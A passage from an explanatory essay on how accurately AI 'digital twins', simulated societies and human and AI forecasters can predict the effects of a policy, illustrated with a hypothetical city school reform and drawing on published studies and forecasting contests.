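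They attribute the missing information to how each person responds to a particular question, which varies much more between people than the general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, a parent who liked all of the council's earlier reforms may object to a new one because of a bus route. In one dataset, a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific variation, and the model recovered 10%. But people have no earlier answers about a plan that nobody has seen before. The training that helped with distributions doesn't solve this either. One model trained on SocSci210 explained 7.57% of individual variation in the studies used for its training and 0.73% in new ones.

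Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the digital twins distorted the people they represented. These five distortions are also the main findings of the version in *Science Advances*, according to a news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
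- They leaned on stereotypes. Their answers were closest of all to those of a model that knew only the demographic facts.
- They represented some groups better than others, with higher accuracy for people who had more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They had a slant of their own. They expressed more trust in other people than the participants did, and more acceptance of technology such as hiring by algorithm.
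- They were too rational and knew too much. Zhang and Ma found the same with other models: in a vaccination scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, five models refused in between 0.2% and 9.4% of cases.

A council that used such twins to plan a vaccination campaign would expect almost no refusals. In the school example, the twins would be least reliable for poorer and less educated parents, who may have the most at stake in their children's schooling.

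Checking whether the simulated residents seem realistic doesn't catch these errors. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. In one of the paper's examples, a city's simulation shows all conservative residents preferring paper forms, so planners cut back online outreach to them.

### Twins from interviews

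*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for AI models of individual people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. The November 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants.

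On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, so those facts again added little. Twins that also had the interview and the other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time, while the participants themselves repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The added information therefore closed two thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. It also roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including the lack of variety.

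These results seem hard to reconcile with an explained variation of 3%. The better model may account for some of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, work and politics, which people also talk about when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they still estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new situations. Ahn and colleagues also found that models recovered the most individual variation on political questions, especially party and ideology.

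*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a study from Germany, fits this reading. Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 questions from the same survey that the models hadn't seen. The best twins reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the correlation in the 19 studies. A city with good survey records might therefore learn something useful from twins about its residents' general outlook. But the city wants to know how residents would respond to a new timetable, and the weaker results are a better guide to how well twins would predict that.

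The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games, which participants played for real money. Twins that had this data were off by 0.29 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.

The twins also still overestimated effects. In the five experiments, the typical overestimate fell from 8.2 times the real effect for twins given demographic facts to 4.9 times for those given interviews and surveys. One of the experiments had almost no effect on real people. Twins given interviews correctly showed none, but those given demographic facts showed a significant positive effect and those given survey answers showed a significant negative one.

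Investors are already funding companies that sell simulated research, though these questions remain unsettled. Simile, a start-up that grew out of the interview research, sells panels of synthetic respondents and raised $100 million in February 2026, as Kinzinger and Hartmann note. Aaru, which also sells synthetic research, raised money in late 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Accuracy figures from such firms are claims about their own products, and a buyer should ask what the average answer would have scored on the same questions. In the reanalysis of the 19 studies, the twins scored 75.8 out of 100 and the average answer 76.9. Academic work often omits this comparison too. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that favoured using models in place of people. Nine contained no empirical test, 33 tested only aggregate results, and four reported how well the models predicted individuals.

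### Predictions alongside real answers

A council doesn't have to choose between twins and people. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose trials in which a model predicts everyone's answer and researchers collect real answers from some of the participants. In a simple version, the estimate for each group is

average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those interviewed.

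Suppose 1,000 parents are randomly assigned to the new timetable and 1,000 to the old, and the model predicts approval of 70% and 50%, an effect of 20 points. Researchers interview a random 100 from each group and find that the predictions were 15 points too high for the new timetable and 5 points too high for the old. The corrected figures are 55% and 45%, an effect of 10 points, half what the model predicted. Because the interviewed parents are chosen at random, the corrected estimate has no systematic error, however bad the model is.

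A bad model just saves very little work. If predictions cost nothing and researchers weight them as well as possible, the number of interviews needed for a given precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers within each group. A correlation of 0.2 would save 4% of the interviews, and the 0.59 from the German survey would save 35%. Because the twins don't distinguish well between individuals, researchers have to pay for more interviews than they would with better twins, even if they care only about the average effect.

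### A survey today and a policy for years

All of these studies compare a simulated answer with one a real person could give at the time. A perfect digital twin of the family with the open kitchen would also have asked for an open kitchen, and a perfect digital twin of a parent would judge the timetable as that parent does before living with it. Interviews in a mixed trial can correct a model's errors about what parents think now, but nobody can interview a random sample of 100 of the city's future 25-year-olds.

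Researchers could instead add what has happened in the meantime to the twin's prompt and repeat the questions. Zhang and Ma tried something similar with a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic. They gave models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events, and compared the answers with what people had said at that point. The information made almost no difference to accuracy, although the models usually recognised the dates and events. For one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 regardless of the information provided. Adding "you have now lived under this reform for twelve years" to a prompt may therefore not do much either.

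Long-running surveys could test whether AI models of people predict how those people's answers change over time. One German survey has followed households for 41 years, through job losses, moves and changes of government. Kinzinger and Hartmann withheld some questions from their "twins", which are models of individual respondents. In a harder test, researchers would build the twins from what people said in 2005, describe what happened to those people afterwards, and compare the twins' answers with what the same people said in 2015. The model would need to know nothing about those ten years beyond the description, which is difficult to arrange with models trained on recent text.

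Even digital twins that passed the test would answer separately, so their answers would miss how parents affect one another. Real parents talk to their neighbours, move to be near a school they like and vote out councillors, and what each of them does changes the city for the others.

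## Can an economy, an epidemic or a whole society be simulated in advance?

A system-level simulation tries to reproduce how one change leads to others across a whole economy, epidemic or society. For example, when a family moves to be near a popular school, rents there go up, a poorer family leaves, and the school its children attended has fewer pupils the next year. Researchers have built such simulations for decades, mostly without language models, and in a few fields enough time has passed to compare old simulations with what happened.

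### State, rules and runs

A simulation starts from a state, the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the city, it might include the pupils and teachers at each school, and the rents and jobs in each neighbourhood. Rules of change turn this year's state into next year's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, write the rules for a simulated society as two equations:

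*B*ₜ = *f*(*P*, *E*ₜ)

*E*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*E*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

Here *P* is the population, *E*ₜ is its environment at step *t*, and *B*ₜ is what people do at that step. The rule *f* gives their behaviour in that environment, and *g* gives the environment that results from their behaviour. The same people respond to the changed environment at the next step.

The rules contain numbers that nobody knows, such as the share of parents who move house when a nearby school improves. Modellers calibrate the simulation by trying different values and keeping those that best reproduce past data. A careful team leaves a few recent years out of the calibration and checks whether the simulation reproduces them. The modellers then run the simulation forward from today's state twice, with and without the reform. The difference between the two runs is the simulated treatment effect. The council can't make this comparison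 in reality, but the simulated result depends on the modellers' rules, which govern both runs.

### Correction by new measurements

Engineers who operate a digital twin of a machine don't let it run for long without checking it. Suppose the twin of a pump predicts that a bearing is at 80°C and a sensor reads 84°C. Neither figure is exact, so the software combines them:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), where *K* = *V*ₚ/(*V*ₚ + *V*ₘ).

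*V*ₚ and *V*ₘ are the squares of the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is typically off by 3 degrees and the sensor by 1, *K* is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the twin continues from 83.6°C. Frequent corrections keep errors from accumulating. If the sensor keeps reading higher than the prediction, the engineers learn that a rule is wrong or the pump is wearing out.

Weather services correct their models of the atmosphere in much the same way, several times a day. Their forecasts have improved for decades, and they have two advantages over people who model a city. Physicists know the main laws that govern air, water and heat, which don't change when somebody publishes a forecast. Meteorologists also find out quickly when they are wrong. A centre that issues a five-day forecast twice a day can score 730 of them a year, so it can spot a recurring error and test a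 remedy within months. A simulation of how the school reform affects 25-year-olds could not be scored until the end of year 19.

### Climate projections and the emissions they assumed

Climate models rely on similar physics but project decades ahead. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later warming. Ten matched it to within the margin of uncertainty.

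Each projection assumed how forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system, would change, and calculated how much warming would follow. Forcing depends largely on how much people emit, while the warming it causes depends on physics. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade because it assumes that forcing will grow by 0.6 watts per square metre, and the real figures are 0.2°C and 0.4 watts. The projected warming is 50% too high, but the model and the real climate both warm by 0.5°C per watt. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

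The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. The model's warming per unit of forcing was therefore roughly 21% too high (1.54 ÷ 1.27), which was within the margin of uncertainty.

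Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made their response too strong. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. The two errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures came out about right.

Like climate scientists, the city could project the reform's effects under several assumptions about the job market. But it has no stable laws, like those of physics, on which to base the projections.

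### Epidemic forecasts over weeks

Epidemics are partly mechanical, since each infected person infects others. How many they infect depends on how often people meet, and people meet less often when the news gets worse. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. By May 2022 it had more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

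Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the models on their forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. One was a simple baseline that centred its forecast on the latest week's deaths. Eighteen of the other 27 did better than the baseline. The most accurate, an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline.

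Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast twenty weeks ahead for all fifty states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error, chiefly because they underestimated how far deaths might rise. The models were still useful at four weeks. The baseline's error had almost doubled by then, and 19 models beat it, compared with 11 at one week.

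The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Only seven explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues also point out that a forecast can affect the epidemic. If people stay at home because of an alarming forecast, fewer will die than it predicted, and it will look wrong.

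### Societies made of language models

Researchers can also supply the rule *f* by asking a language model what each household would do, instead of writing an equation for how households behave. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Hong Kong with 500 million synthetic household personas, based on survey data about income, spending, assets, debts and attitudes. In its largest run, 12 million simulated households decided whether to borrow for a purchase of 20,000 yuan, and then for one of 30,000 yuan. A ledger calculated each household's cash and debts over the following year. The run took just under four hours on fourteen graphics processors.

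Li and colleagues did not compare this run with real purchases. No household's choice affected another's, so the run was more like a very large survey than a society. All 2.36 million households whose decision makers were 65 or older put off the purchase at both prices. Li and colleagues want to check this pattern against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasting.

They did test their models on two kinds of real data. On survey questions about household finance, the main model matched the recorded answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer. The other test used the spending of 1,060 urban households in 2018, when China cut income tax. The model with the smallest error per household predicted average spending 19.7% below the real figure. That understates the simulation's error, because two thirds of each forecast came from the household's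 earlier recorded spending and the model simulated only the last four months. For those months, the model predicted an average of 30,100 yuan per household, 39% below the roughly 49,700 needed to match the real average.

Zhang and colleagues tested SocioVerse2 on a wider range of outcomes, including these four:

| Simulated population | Real outcome | Result | Real data that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
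| 5,000 US households, expanded to 250,000 | Monthly consumer confidence, 2020 to early 2026 | Correlation of 0.96 | The previous month's official figure, blended into each estimate |
| 300 US manufacturers | Monthly index of manufacturing activity, late 2023 to mid-2026 | Average error of 0.892 points, against 0.894 for assuming no change | Economic data and news up to the 21st of each month |
| 600 German car buyers | Each brand's monthly share of new cars, 2023 to mid-2026 | Average gap of 0.44 percentage points | The actual shares, which the researchers used to adjust the results |
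| 19,235 agents representing Chicago's 2.65 million residents | Segregation in the 2010 census | Black–White index of 0.78, against 0.835 in the census | The census pattern, with 15% of households moved at random before the start |

Much of the accuracy in the consumer confidence test came from recent official figures. In a separate US evaluation, the average error rose from 1.36 to 2.53 points when the researchers stopped blending in the previous month's figure. A council that simulates year 19 has no real figure for year 18 to blend in. The manufacturing test was more independent, because it covered months after the language model's training data ended. The simulation barely beat the assumption of no change in that test, although it predicted the direction of the monthly change 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for market forecasts.

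Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't directly validate a "what if" run, because the alternative never happened. Much of the field tests less than they do. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on language-model societies relied for validation mainly on whether people or other models judged the simulation believable.

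### How simulated societies depart from real ones

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained how a model that fits the past can mislead a government. At the time, economists used models with hundreds of equations, largely fitted to past correlations. In older data, for example, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might try to create jobs by allowing more inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The correlation held only under the policy people were used to. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

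The city would face the same problem if 2% of families moved between school districts each year before the reform, when all its schools were much alike. A simulation calibrated on those years will keep moving 2% of families after the reform, although many more may move once parents can see which schools are due to convert next year. Modellers can try to represent what parents want instead of what they usually do, so that simulated behaviour changes with the policy, but then they have to get those wants right.

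Past data may not be enough to show which rules are right. In the Chicago study, households in one version of the economist Thomas Schelling's classic rule considered only the race of their neighbours, and the Black–White index reached 0.788. With language-model households that also considered schools, safety, housing costs and transport, it reached 0.782. That index alone gives little reason to prefer either rule, though Zhang and colleagues could tell them apart by also looking at other groups. The choice matters to the council because a school reform could lead many families to move under the second rule but would move nobody under Schelling's.

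In a starker case from Li and colleagues' tax study, two models had similar average errors, about 51,300 and 54,000 yuan per household per year. The tax cut gave households an average of 221 yuan over three months. In response, households spent 904 yuan less in the model with the smaller error and 503 yuan more in the other. A finance ministry that picked the more accurate model would therefore have expected the tax cut to shrink demand.

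Errors that hardly show in one year can also grow over a long simulation. Suppose a neighbourhood with 1,000 pupils loses 2% of them each year after the reform, but the simulation assumes 1%.

| End of year | Real pupils | Simulated pupils | Simulation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 990 | 1% |
| 5 | 904 | 951 | 5% |
| 10 | 817 | 904 | 11% |
| 19 | 681 | 826 | 21% |

If the council closes the local school once the neighbourhood has fewer than 700 pupils, the real school closes in year 18 and the simulated one in year 36. The closure will probably drive more families away, which the simulation will also miss. Entering the real number of pupils every year, as the engineers do with their pump, would keep each one-year forecast within about 1%, but the council has to decide before those numbers exist.

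Small differences in wording can have larger effects when simulated people react to one another. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with one description of their character and 23.0% with a reworded version, a difference of 75 points. Against opponents that followed fixed strategies, the rewording made an average difference of 27 points. Interaction amplified the effect in three of the four model families and reduced it in the fourth. Li and colleagues also found large effects of wording. In one exploratory test, a larger purchase goal and credit limit raised simulated spending by about 17,100 yuan when the model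 read the scenario in English and 1,200 yuan when it read it in Chinese.

Finally, the past may contain nothing like the situation that the simulation has to predict. Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, summarises Dokyun Lee's argument that models fitted to data do well on cases similar to those in the data, but that nobody can validate them on new kinds of cases, for which there are no data. Climate models could go beyond past temperatures because the physics stayed the same, but nothing guarantees that the job market will keep working as it has. All the city's records of how schooling affects earnings come from people who started work before AI could do much of what offices hire beginners to do. If employers stop hiring beginners for that work, the reform could raise test scores as planned but do little for the pupils once they are adults. Modellers can include a guess about this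 in the simulation, but they have no data to calibrate it.

A language model won't necessarily supply the missing knowledge. Li and colleagues asked two of their models about the effects of the tax cut, and moving its date from 2018 to 2031 did not change any of the chosen answers in 12 comparisons per model. One model's answer was always that it could not determine the effect, which was arguably the better answer.

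### Finding faults and ranking options

Defenders of these simulations argue that they can be useful without being accurate. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) assembled 8.3 billion personas in *MatrAIx* for testing AI systems and other digital products. They write that even an imperfect population, if it is varied enough, can expose failures and difficulties for particular groups before a launch. In their main behavioural test, which supports only part of this claim, the simulated users behaved as their personas required in 366 of 400 trials. This shows that they follow a description, but not whether real people who fit it would do the same.

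The argument is strongest when someone can check the fault directly. A simulated school day might show that the new timetable needs forty buses at half past nine. The council's staff can count the buses and find only thirty, so the council can act on the result without trusting the simulated parents. A run that shows no faults is much weaker evidence, because the simulation's rules may leave out whatever would have gone wrong.

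A simulation can also get every figure wrong and still rank two new plans correctly, because errors that affect both equally don't change their order, provided nobody designed either plan to score well in that simulator. The errors are less likely to cancel when the council compares a new timetable with the present one, because calibration on current data makes the simulation accurate for the present timetable but not necessarily for the new one. If 12% of pupils drop out now and 14% would do so under the new timetable, a simulation could get the 12% exactly right but predict 9% for the new timetable, making the worse option look better.

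Running several simulations with different rules gives some protection. The COVID-19 ensemble was more accurate overall than any of the models it combined. Disagreement between simulations is useful too. If a neighbourhood empties under one plausible set of rules and fills up under another, the council learns that its decision depends on how parents choose where to live, and can study that before converting more schools. But the simulations can all agree and still be wrong if they all assume that employers will want the same skills in nineteen years.

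## How far ahead are human and AI forecasts accurate?

A council that doubts its simulations can ask forecasters instead. Forecasters can draw on simulations, past reforms, statistics and the news, and they answer with a probability. Researchers have compared a great many forecasts with what happened, so the accuracy of forecasts is much better documented than that of simulated societies.

### Scoring a probability

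Suppose the council asks, before the reform starts, whether the city's eight-year-olds will read better on average at the end of year 2 than today's eight-year-olds do. A forecaster answers 70%. The Brier score is the squared gap between this probability and the result, which counts as 1 if reading improves and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if reading improves and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

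Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say 70%. If they say 90% to sound more certain, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, and even a short series can depend heavily on one event. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, with Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. On 16 races, the day before the vote, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska was still counting votes, but the superforecasters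 score better whoever wins there. In Iowa they gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%, and that one race accounts for about 40% of the gap in scores.

Forecasters also need to be calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities broadly matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone also isn't enough to guide a choice. If a quarter of school reforms last ten years, a forecaster who answers 25% for every reform is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a council which ones will last.

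### AI forecasters on short questions

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

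In Metaculus's FutureEval forecasting contest, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

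On 20 August, a bot was leading another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, and bots held three of the top five places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives these standings as one reason for a change of mind. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

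Critics have two main objections to the ForecastBench result. The first is that the human scores are old. They come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. The second, made in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters usually work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and does not appear to have published results by early December. FutureEval avoids the problem of old scores because its professionals compete again each season.

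The other objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question, and the answers of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, although a close match doesn't prove copying. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 sets were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because the price in the question was ten days older.

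ForecastBench's own baseline models provide a more direct test, because they answered the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The leading systems have tools that these models lack, so they probably lose less without a price. AI systems had also matched the superforecasters by May 2026 on questions drawn from data series rather than markets. Still, there is no market on how well one city's eight-year-olds will read, so the council should ask a vendor how well its system forecasts without a market price.

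### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

According to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions in the spring round of FutureEval were due to resolve between January and May 2026. The council's question about 25-year-olds would resolve at the end of year 19.

AI systems also make long-range forecasts. For his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. One AI forecaster took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and answered 7%. Another answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them before 2040.

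Researchers can, however, score forecasts about 2022 that people made in the 1990s. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. The researchers counted people as experts on a subject if it was a substantial part of their professional work.

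| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Nuclear experts warned of new nuclear powers more often than non-experts did, but when they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Error grew faster for borders, where forecasting 25 years ahead instead of 5 added roughly 0.10 to the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for nuclear weapons.

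The scores in the table are much better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets for always saying 50%, mostly because the events were rare. For borders over 25 years, giving every case the true overall rate of 23% would have scored about 0.17, while the forecasters scored about 0.15. They had some foresight, and nobody in 1997 could have known the true rate, but the margin is small.

The difference may be because a country can't build a bomb without years of work on reactors or enrichment, and specialists know what to look for. If so, a council should expect long-range forecasts to be most accurate where the causes are slow and already visible. The number of 25-year-olds in the city in year 19 is fairly predictable because all of them are alive today, but their wages are much harder to predict.

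Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, the period was fairly calm, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The evidence also covers 25 years of a single history, a sample small enough that one event could have reversed the ranking of experts and non-experts. On average, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, and the experts scored better on their 10- and 25-year forecasts (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73).

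Forecasting over long periods also requires arithmetic that people find hard. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. For example, a 2% chance each year that a new council scraps the reform becomes about 10% over five years and 32% over nineteen. Most forecasters in the study who saw a substantial risk in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

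### Old predictions that nobody can score

Few other studies cover such long periods, though people have long predicted the distant future. Luke Muehlhauser looked for usable records on behalf of Open Philanthropy and explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* why he learned so little from them.

Many old predictions are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even precise predictions can be hard to check, because official statistics change or disappear. A 1967 prediction gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the actual number disagree substantially, and one of them counts only people aged 15 and over.

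Forecasters also seldom recorded how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result if they were made with 50% confidence, but a terrible one if they were made with 90%. Without comparing the forecasts to a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, nobody can tell whether the correct predictions were hard to make. Forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate, since even the best-known exercises apparently had no plan to check the results.

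The council can avoid most of these problems by writing questions that can be scored. It could replace "Former pupils will be thriving", which is too vague to score, with "At least 80% of the pupils who enter reformed schools in year 1 will be in paid work or full-time study when they turn 25". It would also need to name the records it will use and make sure that someone keeps collecting them. This would help whoever checks the forecast in year 19, but the council still wouldn't know now whether to believe it.

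### What a good short record leaves open

A forecaster's excellent record on short-term questions is weak evidence of how accurate their long-term forecasts will be, though it is a reasonable basis for choosing between forecasters when nothing better is available. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) likewise describes superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

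Most things stay as they are over a few months, so a forecaster who understands the present and keeps up with the news will do well. But the pay of 25-year-olds in nineteen years depends on companies and technologies that may not exist yet. Forecasters also learn from quick results, as weather services do, and few people will ever see enough nineteen-year forecasts resolve to learn from them in the same way.

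Long forecasts also tend to fail together. A hundred questions about the city in year 19 may all depend on whether AI has taken over the work that beginners do, whereas a hundred questions about next month's elections, storms and share prices give roughly a hundred separate tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one by November.

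AI forecasters might improve enough to forecast accurately further ahead than people can. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubt that AI will outdo people even on short-range questions. They argue that much of the error in forecasting elections and similar events comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle the disagreement, because the bots are improving steadily and will either clearly pass the best people or level off. But that comparison will use short-range questions, and if an AI is tested on old questions that looked nineteen years ahead, the answers may already be in its training data.

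### Scoring a forecast before the outcome arrives

The simplest way to get some information sooner is to ask forecasters for earlier predictions too. Someone who thinks the reform will improve lives at 25 should be willing to predict what will have changed by the end of year 2, such as how many pupils regularly miss school. If those early forecasts fail, the council has reason to doubt the long one. If they succeed, that is weaker evidence for the long one, because the early measure may have little to do with life at 25.

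Forecasters can make that connection explicit by breaking the long question into a chain of conditional ones. Suppose they see a 60% chance that absence falls by the end of year 2. If it falls, they put the chance of reaching the 80% target for work or study at 70%. If it doesn't, they put it at 40%. Their overall forecast is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58.

At the end of year 2, when the reform has reached only a fifth of the schools, the council can score the 60% forecast and move the overall forecast to 70% or 40%. It can't test the two conditional probabilities until year 19, and then only the one whose condition came true. Errors also compound in longer chains. If a plan needs four steps to succeed, and forecasters give each a 90% chance when the true figure is 80%, they will give the whole plan a 66% chance instead of 41%.

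AI systems may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested both kinds in about late 2025. Experts at the institute think AI systems have improved since but still trail the best superforecasters, and they expect better measurements in a few months. One of their methods uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare an AI's conditional forecast with how often the result follows.

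When no result will arrive in time, an organiser can score forecasters against one another, a method called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and members of each earn rewards for predicting the other group's median answer. If they can't coordinate and they expect the others to think carefully, their best strategy should be to work out the most accurate answer they can. But the method rewards agreement, so a forecaster who thinks the others underestimate AI progress earns more by repeating that underestimate than by correcting it. The three forecasts about colds would score very well under this method, whatever happens by 2040.

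### A probability and a decision

A good forecast gives the council the probability of an event the council has defined. Such forecasts can be very useful, and AI has made them cheap. At $8 a question, 500 forecasts about the city in year 19 would cost $4,000. The council could ask about pay, health, crime and how many former pupils still live in the city.

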